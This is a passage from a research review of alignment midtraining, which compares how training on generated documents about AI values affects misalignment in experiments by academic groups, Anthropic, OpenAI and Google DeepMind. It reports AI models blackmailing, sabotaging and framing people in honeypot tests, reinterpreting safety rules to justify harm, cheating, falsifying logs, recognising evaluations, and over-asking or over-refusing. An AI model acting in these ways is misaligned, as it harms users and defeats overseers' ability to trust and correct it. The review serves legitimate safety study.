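Documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed to reach a similar misalignment rate. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These figures don't count the documents themselves, and each curve comes from one training run. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment without documents, so the test can't show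 whether documents still help at that point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may add little to large-scale reasoning training.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude is meant to cultivate judgement. Li and colleagues also used the method to compare ways of writing a specification. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first gave the rules without reasons, the second explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the rules alone.

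The three differed particularly in how often models reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. On Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. Explaining the rules therefore seems to make models less likely to reinterpret them this way, but the experiment gives little support to the view that detailed rules generalise badly.

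### The Dispatch task

Every demonstration in the cheese experiment is compatible with both values. This is rarely true of real fine-tuning data, some of which will favour a motive the developer doesn't want. Baines and colleagues built a task called Dispatch to test the effect of such data. In an invented seafaring world, an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews, and the midtraining documents describe such clerks in one of two ways.

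In the Coin documents, clerks choose the crew with the lowest total quote. In the Charter documents, they follow a charter with no mention of cost. A crew qualifies if its skill is at least the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The clerks assign the run to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. They break ties by longest wait, then most deferrals that quarter, then lowest registry rank.

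In one fine-tuning example, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Only the crew Kest has enough skill, so the charter selects it. Kest is also the cheapest crew. It charges 40 coins for mobilisation, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty, for a total of 405, while the next cheapest crew would cost 510. Kest is the right answer under both rules, so the example contains no information about the clerk's motive.

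The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters). Its base model was trained on 190 million tokens of Charter or Coin documents (47.5 million tokens shown four times), mixed with an equal amount of general text. A control model saw only general text. All models then trained on ordinary instruction data and 8,192 Dispatch examples. The researchers tested them on cases where the rules lead to different choices and the charter's crew costs about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest. Each cell below gives the percentage of responses that chose the charter's crew, followed by the percentage that chose the cheapest crew. The remaining responses chose other crews or were unreadable.

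| Midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favour the cheapest crew | 2% of examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| General text only | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Coin documents | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined the model's motive. But replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones in which the assistant violates the charter by picking the cheapest crew cut charter-following from 90 to 13 per cent. Extending Charter midtraining to a billion tokens hardly helped, and the same 164 examples still left charter-following at 17 per cent.

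In the other direction, the Coin-trained GLM model's preference weakened but did not reverse, although the main text describes a reversal. It chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time, down from 92, and the charter's crew 38 per cent of the time. After the same fine-tuning, the control model chose the charter's crew 77 per cent of the time, so the Coin documents kept much of their influence. No other model resisted so strongly. On the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the preference did reverse, to 78 per cent for the charter's crew and 17 per cent for the cheapest. The GLM result may also be unreliable, because 38 per cent of the Coin-trained model's answers were unreadable after one version of the fine-tuning.

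This fragility is roughly what Bayes' rule suggests. The ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well, so the 164 conflicting ones are the only evidence about the motive, and they all support profit. Choosing the cheapest crew fits every example, while following the charter fits 98 per cent of them, so training that lowers the loss should favour profit. The developer would want the model to treat the 164 examples as mistakes, but the loss doesn't mark them as mistakes.

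Baines and colleagues variously give the amount of conflicting data as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The 164 examples are each 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so they should total between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. The lowest figure therefore looks wrong, and the highest may count both passes over the data. Only the assistant's replies enter the loss, and these make up about 2 per cent of each example, so at most about 4,000 tokens in each pass trained the model to prefer profit.

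Talking to the model would not have revealed the change. The researchers quizzed both Charter-trained models, with and without the conflicting examples, on the charter. They also asked how the models would choose a crew and handle everyday dilemmas, such as whether to honour a fairness policy or buy from a cheaper supplier. The two models knew the charter equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate. In a separate test on Gemma 3 27B, reminding a Charter-trained model to follow the charter, mentioning it only by name, had no significant effect, but putting the full rules in the prompt did.

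Results on the agentic misalignment evaluation were less bleak. Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B with some of the demonstrations replaced by ones that violate the specification. Replacing 2 per cent of them raised misalignment from 6 to 31 per cent in the model trained on the documents, and from 44 to 65 per cent in the model that was not. The increases were similar, but the model trained on the documents was still less than half as misaligned as the other. When 20 per cent were replaced, however, it was as misaligned as the original model. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and returned to its original level only at 80 per cent.

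### Rules that the demonstrations leave out

A developer can't demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation, so midtraining is most attractive if it can supply rules that the fine-tuning data never covers. In another version of Dispatch, the fine-tuning examples consistently followed the charter rather than choosing the cheapest crew, but no answer depended on two of the charter's seven clauses, the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals. Both clauses appeared throughout the Charter documents.

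Both the control and Charter-trained models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly. On the other two clauses, midtraining raised charter-following from 19 to 53 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's smaller gain may be partly due to chance. In the experiment with ambiguous examples, four Gemma control models that differed only in how much general text they had seen chose the charter's crew 26 to 43 per cent of the time. Most conditions had a single training run, so differences of around ten points are hard to interpret.

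Even these gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples for the two missing clauses with plain description. About half of the Charter documents contain worked examples, which follow a case through to a decision. The clearest figures come from a test on Gemma 3 12B, in which the researchers removed the worked examples for every clause and fine-tuned the model on ambiguous data. The full documents had raised Charter-following from 22 to 65 per cent, but descriptions alone raised it only to 37 per cent. This suggests that descriptions do shift a model's motive, but only about a third as much as the full documents.

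The same researchers tested whether this problem extends beyond the charter by using an invented programming language, Python 4. Its rules include ending every line with two semicolons, counting list positions from 1 and writing logical operators in capitals. The researchers measured eight rules covered in the documents, only four of which were used in the fine-tuning examples. Before fine-tuning, the midtrained GLM-4.5-Air applied the other four in 75 per cent of test problems written to require them. The rate fell to 68 per cent after 256 examples and 50 per cent after 1,024. For a 12-billion-weight Gemma model, it fell from 48 to 9 per cent.

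None of the examples contradicted the missing rules, but the researchers had selected training solutions that didn't use them. After training on so much Python 4 code without those rules, the model may have learned that programmers don't use them. Any set of demonstrations that omits part of a specification could have this effect, since the next-token loss also lowers the probability of whatever the demonstrations don't contain.

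In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) examine what makes documents about a constitution effective. In their subtitle, they attribute the gains to the presence of the constitution's content. Baines and colleagues summarise the results as positive in several settings but weaker when a model has to resist active pressure or conflict after SFT. This fits the results in Dispatch, where the model had clearly absorbed the charter's content but often failed to act on it.

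Dispatch is an artificial setting with simple choices, and its instruction training used only about a tenth of the tokens in the full Olmo 3 post-training recipe. Baines and colleagues copied public methods for their own experiments and expect large developers to have more effective ones. Their results are therefore better evidence about how midtraining can fail than about how often it fails in commercial models.

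### Persistence through later training

A commercial model goes through RL and much unrelated fine-tuning after midtraining. To test RL, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason. They trained a base Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights on the Charter documents, then added the resulting change in weights to the public instruction-tuned version, a step they call grafting. They then trained the grafted model on ambiguous Dispatch cases with either SFT or RL.

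After SFT, the grafted model followed the charter more often than a control, by 34 points according to the main text and 20 according to the full results. After RL without a reasoning step, the gap was 8 points and both models preferred the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, the Charter documents gave a moderate advantage before RL, which shrank slightly during training. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest one anyway.

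RL may weaken the effect because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. Before any Dispatch training, the grafted model chose the cheapest crew 32 per cent of the time and the charter's crew 26 per cent. On ambiguous cases, acting on either motive earns the same reward, so the reward does not favour reversing that order. Nobody has tested this explanation. Results from developers are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, midtraining effects tended to disappear during reasoning training at OpenAI, while effects of documents about Claude's constitution could survive RL at Anthropic.

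Unrelated fine-tuning can also weaken a value. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports an attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals, a value that ordinary safety training barely addresses. One copy of the model trained on about 2,500 documents that present concern for animal welfare as part of competent decision-making. Another trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and research ethics, and a model grades the answers.

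| Unrelated conversations after training | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The early advantage can't be attributed to format alone, because the two training sets differ in much more than that. The loss covered whole documents but only the replies in the conversations, so the model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the model trained on conversations from 0.19 million. As further training on unrelated conversations increased from 2,500 to 5,000 examples, the first model's score rose by about 4 points and the second's by about 10, which suggests that the test partly rewards skill at answering questions. After 5,000 examples, the difference between the two models was no longer significant.

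This seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where the effect survived more than two million fine-tuning conversations. The researchers suggest that the order of training may explain the difference. In the comparison above, they trained an already instruction-tuned model on the documents, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* used base models. The amount of text also differed, from a few million tokens in one study to at least 500 million in the other.

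Documents that described compassion as a trait of AI assistants worked better than documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. Scores also varied with the model that generated the documents. With identical templates, documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 for Grok-4-Fast. However, the comparison used one training run per generator, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also the judge, so the result may reflect preference leakage.

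The model trained on animal-welfare documents was also more compassionate towards humans than a model trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal-welfare documents never mentioned humans. The difference remained significant after fine-tuning. The test had only 15 questions, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, but the result still raises the possibility that documents about one trait can change others.

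### Behaviours that documents link together

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such links on purpose. They wrote documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Another, Quanquer, is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. A third, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. They trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the character's first habit.

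After both stages, the second habit appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers to questions designed to elicit it. For example, a model that had learned to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships drift away. The second habit never appeared after training on the documents alone or after fine-tuning alone. Each rate comes from only ten questions, which the model answered ten times each, but the difference from zero held for all three characters and both models.

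This resembles model spec midtraining, but with a harmful result. In the cheese experiment, documents linked a preference for cream cheese to a wider set of values, and fine-tuning on that preference brought out those values. Here, the documents linked a harmless style to a harmful habit. A developer who generates documents about an ideal assistant might therefore create unintended links. If the documents often portray honest assistants as blunt, later training on honesty could also make the model blunt. Testing the model right after midtraining might not reveal the problem.

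The link is fairly specific. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the Quanquer model to be interested in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead of quantum mechanics, the wish to conquer humanity appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers. Results were similar for the other two characters. Further training therefore does not always release the second habit, and a developer could try several fine-tuning sets without finding the one that does.

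Links can also form chains. The researchers added 1,000 documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both whisky and the rubber-duck style, but a model fine-tuned only on that style recommended whisky in 64 per cent of the relevant answers. In equivalent tests, the rate was 71 per cent for Quanquer and 100 per cent for Acaciawl. Searching a corpus for documents that mention both behaviours would therefore not reveal the cause.

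Developers can look for such links by prompting a model, which takes less compute than fine-tuning it. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the document-trained models to adopt the first habit, without fine-tuning them, the second appeared in 45 to 56 per cent of answers. Developers could test a midtrained model this way before choosing their demonstrations, although they would still have to guess which habits to ask for and what to look for in the answers. Training the model to unlearn the second habit can prevent it from appearing, but only if the developer already knows what it is.

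Other researchers are trying to control what models generalise from later training. Inoculation prompting adds explicit context to examples of unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show the behaviour elsewhere. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea before fine-tuning. According to Baines and colleagues, the paper shows that midtraining can influence which properties generalise from later SFT and RL, but that the effect is sensitive to the training configuration and to cues in the context.

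## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report from their own models

Between March and June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described training their own models on generated text about how an AI should behave. The models were much closer to commercial products than most of those in the experiments above, but the companies' results differed. Anthropic found large gains that lasted through RL. OpenAI found that most of the effect disappeared outside a narrow kind of test. Google DeepMind improved its model's behaviour, but needed many weeks to get any benefit from documents.

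### Refusals, reasons and advice at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4, from 2025, resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time in the agentic misalignment evaluation. In a longer technical report of the same name, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think Claude 4 models acting as agents fell back on what they had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI.

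Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, but it could also happen if a later stage of training caused the bad behaviour and the safety training had become tied to the name Claude.

The researchers looked for a remedy by fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on several datasets and testing it with honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In these scenarios, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

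They began by training on scenarios much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which a judge model confirmed that the assistant had resisted. Training on these transcripts only lowered the failure rate from 22 to 15 per cent. Picking transcripts with the RLHF preference model worked even less well. The improvement may have been small because the filter changed the data little. If Sonnet 4 resisted the training scenarios about as often as it resisted the test, nearly four fifths of its answers would have passed the filter, and the selected text would have been close to what the model already wrote.

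The researchers then added an instruction while generating the answers and removed it before training. The most effective instruction told the assistant to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. The assistant still resisted every temptation in the filtered data, but it explained its ethical reasons more fully. Training on these answers cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and increasing the dataset to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 per cent. Limiting each dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples didn't explain the difference.

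Kutasov and colleagues didn't want to rely on training data this close to the test, because a good score might then reflect familiarity with the test. They created a "difficult advice" dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Each conversation goes through six steps:

1. The researchers divide Claude's constitution into short sections.
2. For each section, Claude proposes situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
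3. Claude drafts the prompt.
4. Claude reviews the prompt and improves it, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't give.
5. Claude answers, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

In one example, the user is responsible for the cybersecurity of a power grid. Staff must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10 per cent of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25 per cent. The assistant declines to choose a number and suggests faster approval, automatic action for easily reversed measures, and a review of an earlier automated response that cut power to 47,000 customers.

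Training on three million tokens of such conversations lowered the honeypot rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. The resulting model also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations.

Most of this gain depended on the final rewrite, step 6. Without it, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. Omitting step 4 raised the rate only to 2 per cent, within the margin of error. When the answers had an added instruction but no rewrite, honeypot transcripts lowered the rate to about 3 per cent and advice conversations only to 19 per cent. The advice dataset was much smaller, so this isn't a fair test of the two formats. But better answers probably explain at least as much of the saving in tokens as the change of scenario does.

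### Documents about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also expanded Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) into a corpus, much as SDF expands a universe context. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It writes several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrites them. A last step scores the documents for consistency with the constitution and drops those that score poorly.

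The prompts are meant to keep false information out of the corpus. Documents may not invent facts about the outside world, cite experts or link to websites. Some documents should criticise the constitution to give the corpus a realistic mix of opinion, but any quotation from Claude must comply with the constitution. The researchers also banned seven common names, including Chen, Johnson and Sarah, to reduce repetition.

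Kutasov and colleagues added fiction about well-behaved AIs, because a narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. About 12,000 of the stories, or 30 million tokens, showed an AI with good "mental health", such as one that sets boundaries or stays calm in a hard conversation. None of these stories specifically targeted the honeypots. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

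The best mix of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent after fine-tuning on general chat data. The rate was still falling as the corpus approached 350 million tokens. A rate of 19 per cent is still far from safe, and training on the advice dataset produced a lower rate with about a hundredth of the text. The two results come from different starting points and tests, so they aren't an exact comparison of the methods, but they suggest that documents work best as an addition to good demonstrations.

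Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on documents with training on conversations that contained the same information. To turn each document into a conversation, they had Claude write a question that the document would answer, then used a lightly rephrased version of the document as the assistant's reply. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it, but their advantage on open-ended questions about values was small.

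Their explanation is that models learn most facts from documents during pretraining, and mostly learn how to use those facts from conversations. When an assistant states something unfamiliar in a training conversation, the model could learn the fact, or that assistants make things up when asked about this subject. Anthropic's gap could also come partly from which tokens the loss covered. Slocum and colleagues found that conversations implanted beliefs as well as documents did when the loss also covered the user's words.

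A model could also learn to recite the constitution without following it. The experimental models that recalled more of it also blackmailed less, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. This evidence is weak because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could separately improve recall and reduce blackmail. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, so the model had not fully identified itself with the character in the documents.

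To see whether the effect lasts, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Haiku-class model. They trained one only on general chat and agentic data. They trained the other three first on constitutional documents and then on a different dataset each: the same general data, high-quality harmlessness data, or questions about the model's values. All four then went through RL on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that started better aligned kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing actively good behaviour. Because these tasks rewarded the kind of behaviour the documents describe, the experiment doesn't show that the effect would survive a long period of RL on mathematics and programming.

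### Fading effects at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test with the other kind of RL. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the aligned action, and a second copy on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the misaligned action. A third copy skipped this stage. The documents came from the dataset released with *Alignment Pretraining*, and the researchers mixed in no other text.

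All three copies then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents. The three finished models scored about the same on science and programming tests.

On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, models trained on the aligned documents did best and those trained on the misaligned documents did worst, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in that study, and smaller still on questions less similar to the documents.

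The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents mostly scored about the same on seven chat tests. The tests measured compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, as well as deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations, sabotage of oversight and several other failures. The two exceptions were that aligned documents led to less blackmail and misaligned documents led to better scores on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. On every chat test, both models did at least as well as the model trained without extra documents.

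OpenAI suggests that the subject of the documents may matter more than how the AIs in them behave. Training on documents about alignment failures could make such failures more salient to a model, which might then learn good behaviour from RL more efficiently. This would explain why stories about bad AIs sometimes help. OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents make a model better at recognising alignment tests, so that it behaves well when a prompt looks like one, but did not measure this.

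The agentic tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Aligned documents gave the best results on the tests of collusion with other agents and falsified logs, and the worst on a test of checking long documents. The three models' average results across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly. Further RL changed behaviour on the chat and agentic tests more than the documents did, although none of it was about safety.

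### Traits, documents and "1+1" at Google DeepMind

In June 2026, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind reported trying to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of positive traits. They generated documents, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, about a world in which Gemini has these traits. They also generated single-turn conversations that demonstrate the traits, using a process much like Anthropic's. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each prompt with the relevant trait in its instructions, then revised the answer in a separate conversation. They removed the instructions before training.

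They tested the models in four settings that differ from the training data:

- a therapist role in which another model plays a client with worsening delusions and tries to get the therapist to agree with them;
- agentic tasks that put pressure on the model to break rules in order to reach a target;
- the agentic misalignment evaluation;
- a five-turn conversation in which an auditor model, assigned one of the traits, adapts its tactics at each step to make the model violate it.

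Fine-tuning on the demonstrations improved results in all four settings, though only mildly in some. The documents helped in most settings and often added to the benefit of the demonstrations. General capabilities stayed about the same in the successful runs.

The models learned to describe the traits before they learned to show them. The researchers asked abstract questions, such as "What are three important values?", and scored how well the answers matched the list of traits. Early document-trained models did better on these questions but did not reliably show the traits in conversation. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted a value. This agrees with what Baines and colleagues found in their invented seafaring world.

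Training on demonstrations also caused a problem. The researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they generated conversations in which it did. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". Each training example was reasonable, but if every request in the dataset is unclear, a model that always asks for clarification fits the data as well as one that asks only when it needs to. The dataset also has to include clear requests with direct answers, so that always asking for clarification results in a higher loss.

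To find such patterns before training, the team built a tool with three stages:

1. A model reads batches of transcripts and lists recurring structures, phrases and behaviours.
2. The tool merges duplicates and keeps only patterns that turn up in more than one batch.
3. A model counts how often each remaining pattern occurs in a larger sample, using both a loose and a strict definition.

In the conversations, the tool found many answers that opened by validating the user's feelings. The researchers suspected that this habit made the model more likely to go along with delusions, so they removed the examples that contained it and retrained the model. The share of answers that opened this way fell from 26 to 20 per cent, but the new model went along with delusions about as often as before. In a similar test, the researchers removed answers that began by directly agreeing or disagreeing with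 the user's premise. That pattern fell from 52 to 41 per cent, and the delusion score again stayed about the same.

The tests show that a dataset can change how a model writes without changing its safety score. They are less informative about the suspected link to delusions, because more than three quarters of the validating openings remained. Some of the habit probably came from elsewhere in the training data, and filtering the synthetic part would not remove that share.

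Patterns missing from the synthetic data can also cause problems. The synthetic conversations contained no tool use, and some models became worse at using tools. This can distort safety evaluations, because a model may fail to send a blackmail threat only because it can no longer use the email tool. It may even give a made-up ethical reason for the failure, which an evaluator could mistake for a principled refusal. The researchers reduced this problem by mixing in the ordinary SFT data.

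The researchers found it difficult to get any benefit from documents, and their early attempts often severely damaged the model's capabilities. They think it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of one already trained to chat. They also decided in advance which trait each document should show, what Gemini would do to show it, and how the reader would learn why.

The generator kept producing generic corporate praise of Gemini and plots in which a character criticises Gemini before realising it was right, so the team banned both clichés. A document that explained how to balance the traits, and when not to apply them, worked better than a short list. The team based these recommendations on comparisons of successful and unsuccessful runs, and did not test most of them separately.

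### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The developers used different models, documents and later training, so several explanations are possible.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Claude, its constitution and well-behaved AIs; up to about 350 million tokens | AIs in general making aligned or misaligned choices; about 340 million tokens | Gemini showing chosen traits |
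| Later training | General chat data, then RL on harmlessness in the persistence test | SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning | Ordinary SFT data mixed with demonstrations of the traits |
| Main result | Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and better-aligned models kept their lead through RL | No significant average difference on agentic tests | Improvement on most safety tests |

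The amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's results, because their largest corpora were about the same size. The content may matter more. Anthropic carefully rewrites its documents, which name the model and explain its principles, while OpenAI's documents describe AIs in general. Li and colleagues found that explaining rules reduces misalignment, which also favours Anthropic's approach.

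But documents about AIs in general can work too. In an early experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on only 14 million tokens of stories about fictional AIs that follow the constitution, which significantly reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots. The model then went through SFT but not RL, so the result doesn't show that such stories have a lasting effect.

A more convincing explanation is that OpenAI's runs included no safety training. If documents mainly influence what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, as in model spec midtraining, they would have little effect without those examples. Anthropic's persistence test included RL on harmlessness, and Google DeepMind trained on demonstrations of the same traits. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by giving OpenAI's three models safety training or putting Anthropic's models through OpenAI's reasoning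 training, so OpenAI's result can't show that documents would fail in a full commercial pipeline.

OpenAI suggests that adding the documents earlier, during pretraining, might make their influence last longer. Timing can't explain why its results differ from Anthropic's, because both companies added the documents after pretraining and before teaching the model to chat. Other evidence on timing is limited. *Alignment midtraining for animals* notes that text a model learns last may be more salient, but that *Alignment Pretraining* found late documents slightly less effective than documents spread throughout training. *Alignment Pretraining* didn't include reasoning RL, the stage where OpenAI saw the effect fade.

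Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Both companies tested for blackmail and found that documents about aligned AIs reduced it. OpenAI's least encouraging results came from tests of cheating and covert rule-breaking. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods prevent a model from learning to cheat when its RL tasks reward cheating, and they consider the methods a supplement to well-designed rewards.

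The shared result on blackmail also needs some caution, because even OpenAI's documents about misaligned AIs reduced blackmail compared with no documents. Blackmail by a threatened AI is a familiar plot, so any text about AI safety may help a model recognise the test.

### Unreleased data and later disclosures

Outsiders can't check most of these results. OpenAI used public documents, so anyone can repeat the first half of its experiment on an open model, but not on the model OpenAI used. Anthropic published its constitution, many of its prompts and a few sample transcripts, but not the corpora that produced the reported rates. Google DeepMind presents its post as an informal update and gives few exact figures. Baines and colleagues argue that alignment methods need more open stress-testing, partly because the details of data generation and training vary widely and are not always public.

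The companies also decide which results to publish. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it solved a widely reported problem with its own product. OpenAI had less to gain from publishing a negative result, so selective reporting is less of a concern. However, its findings are preliminary and come from one training run per condition.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation, but these scores are particularly hard to interpret. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Models pretrained after Anthropic published the evaluation may also have been trained on descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues used older models for that reason, which makes their experiments better evidence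 for the method than the perfect scores.

Later disclosures have added little about how Anthropic uses such data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" in the training data and says that post-training aims at the values in the constitution. It doesn't say whether any of the synthetic data is documents about the constitution.

According to the system card, Sonnet 5 states much more often than earlier models that it may be in an evaluation, and its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour, but when a model can recognise tests, it is harder to know whether better scores will carry over to ordinary use.

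Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, which the company released in the European Union in July. It confirms that Anthropic trained the model on synthetic text and images, some generated by Anthropic models that are not on the market. The entry does not give the amount or purpose of this data. People outside the company therefore cannot examine some of the models that generated the data, or trace a bias in Opus 5 back to them.

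### A model trained only on generated text

*It's All Training: A Fully Synthetic Single-Stage Recipe for LLMs*, a September 2026 paper from the company PleIAs and several universities, is an example of fuller disclosure from a smaller project. It presents SYNTH, a public corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, generated by turning 58,698 Wikipedia articles into questions, reasoning and answers. The models train on this text from scratch in a single stage, with no separate SFT or RL, so the corpus must already contain the behaviour that other developers add later.

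One fine-tuned generator writes questions about each passage. For variety, the researchers randomly vary six properties of each question, such as its difficulty, its language and the kind of user who might ask it. A second generator receives the question, the original passage and a passage on a related subject, and writes a chain of reasoning and an answer. The reasoning includes symbols that mark individual claims as certain or uncertain.

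The researchers also made 20 per cent of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, so that the model would learn to admit uncertainty. Without them, every question in the corpus would have a confident answer based on its source, and the model would learn to always answer.

They tested this on a model with 13 billion weights, about one billion of which are active at a time. When they asked it about 600 subjects from Wikipedia articles outside the corpus, the model declined to answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for subjects it had trained on. OLMoE, a web-trained model with a similar number of active weights, declined for 7 per cent of the unfamiliar subjects.

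So a developer can use a model's only training stage to teach it the honesty about obscure abbots described at the start of this report. But refusing often is useful only if the model refuses the right questions, and the behaviour is far from perfect. When the SYNTH model did answer questions about unfamiliar subjects, 62 per cent of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 82 per cent for subjects in the corpus. OLMoE was correct 81 per cent of the time on the unfamiliar subjects, probably because its web data covered many of them.

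When uncertainty symbols outnumbered certainty symbols in the 13-billion-weight model's reasoning, the average factual score of its answers fell from 0.50 to 0.41. In a 56-million-weight model, the symbols didn't predict accuracy, although the model made slightly fewer claims when it used more uncertainty symbols.

To separate the effect of the text from that of the architecture, the researchers trained two more 600-million-weight models on ordinary documents, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers until it had extra conversational training, and even then the SYNTH model outscored both by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. In a separate experiment, removing the reasoning from SYNTH while keeping the questions and answers lowered the TruthfulQA score by 9.1 points but hardly affected factual recall.

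These models are small, and the tests mainly measure knowledge and reasoning, so the results can't show whether a fully synthetic corpus would prevent blackmail or cheating. The developer also has to include every behaviour the model needs. The researchers point out that ordinary web data may supply many of these behaviours, including refusal, without anyone designing them.

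## Experiments on traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Readers of the documents that Anthropic and Google DeepMind generated can tell which traits the developers wanted to teach. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait that readers can't see in its training data. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on those lists, came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. It is easier to explain how a model passively inherits length or vocabulary, because those properties are present in the text itself.

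### Number sequences from a teacher with a preference

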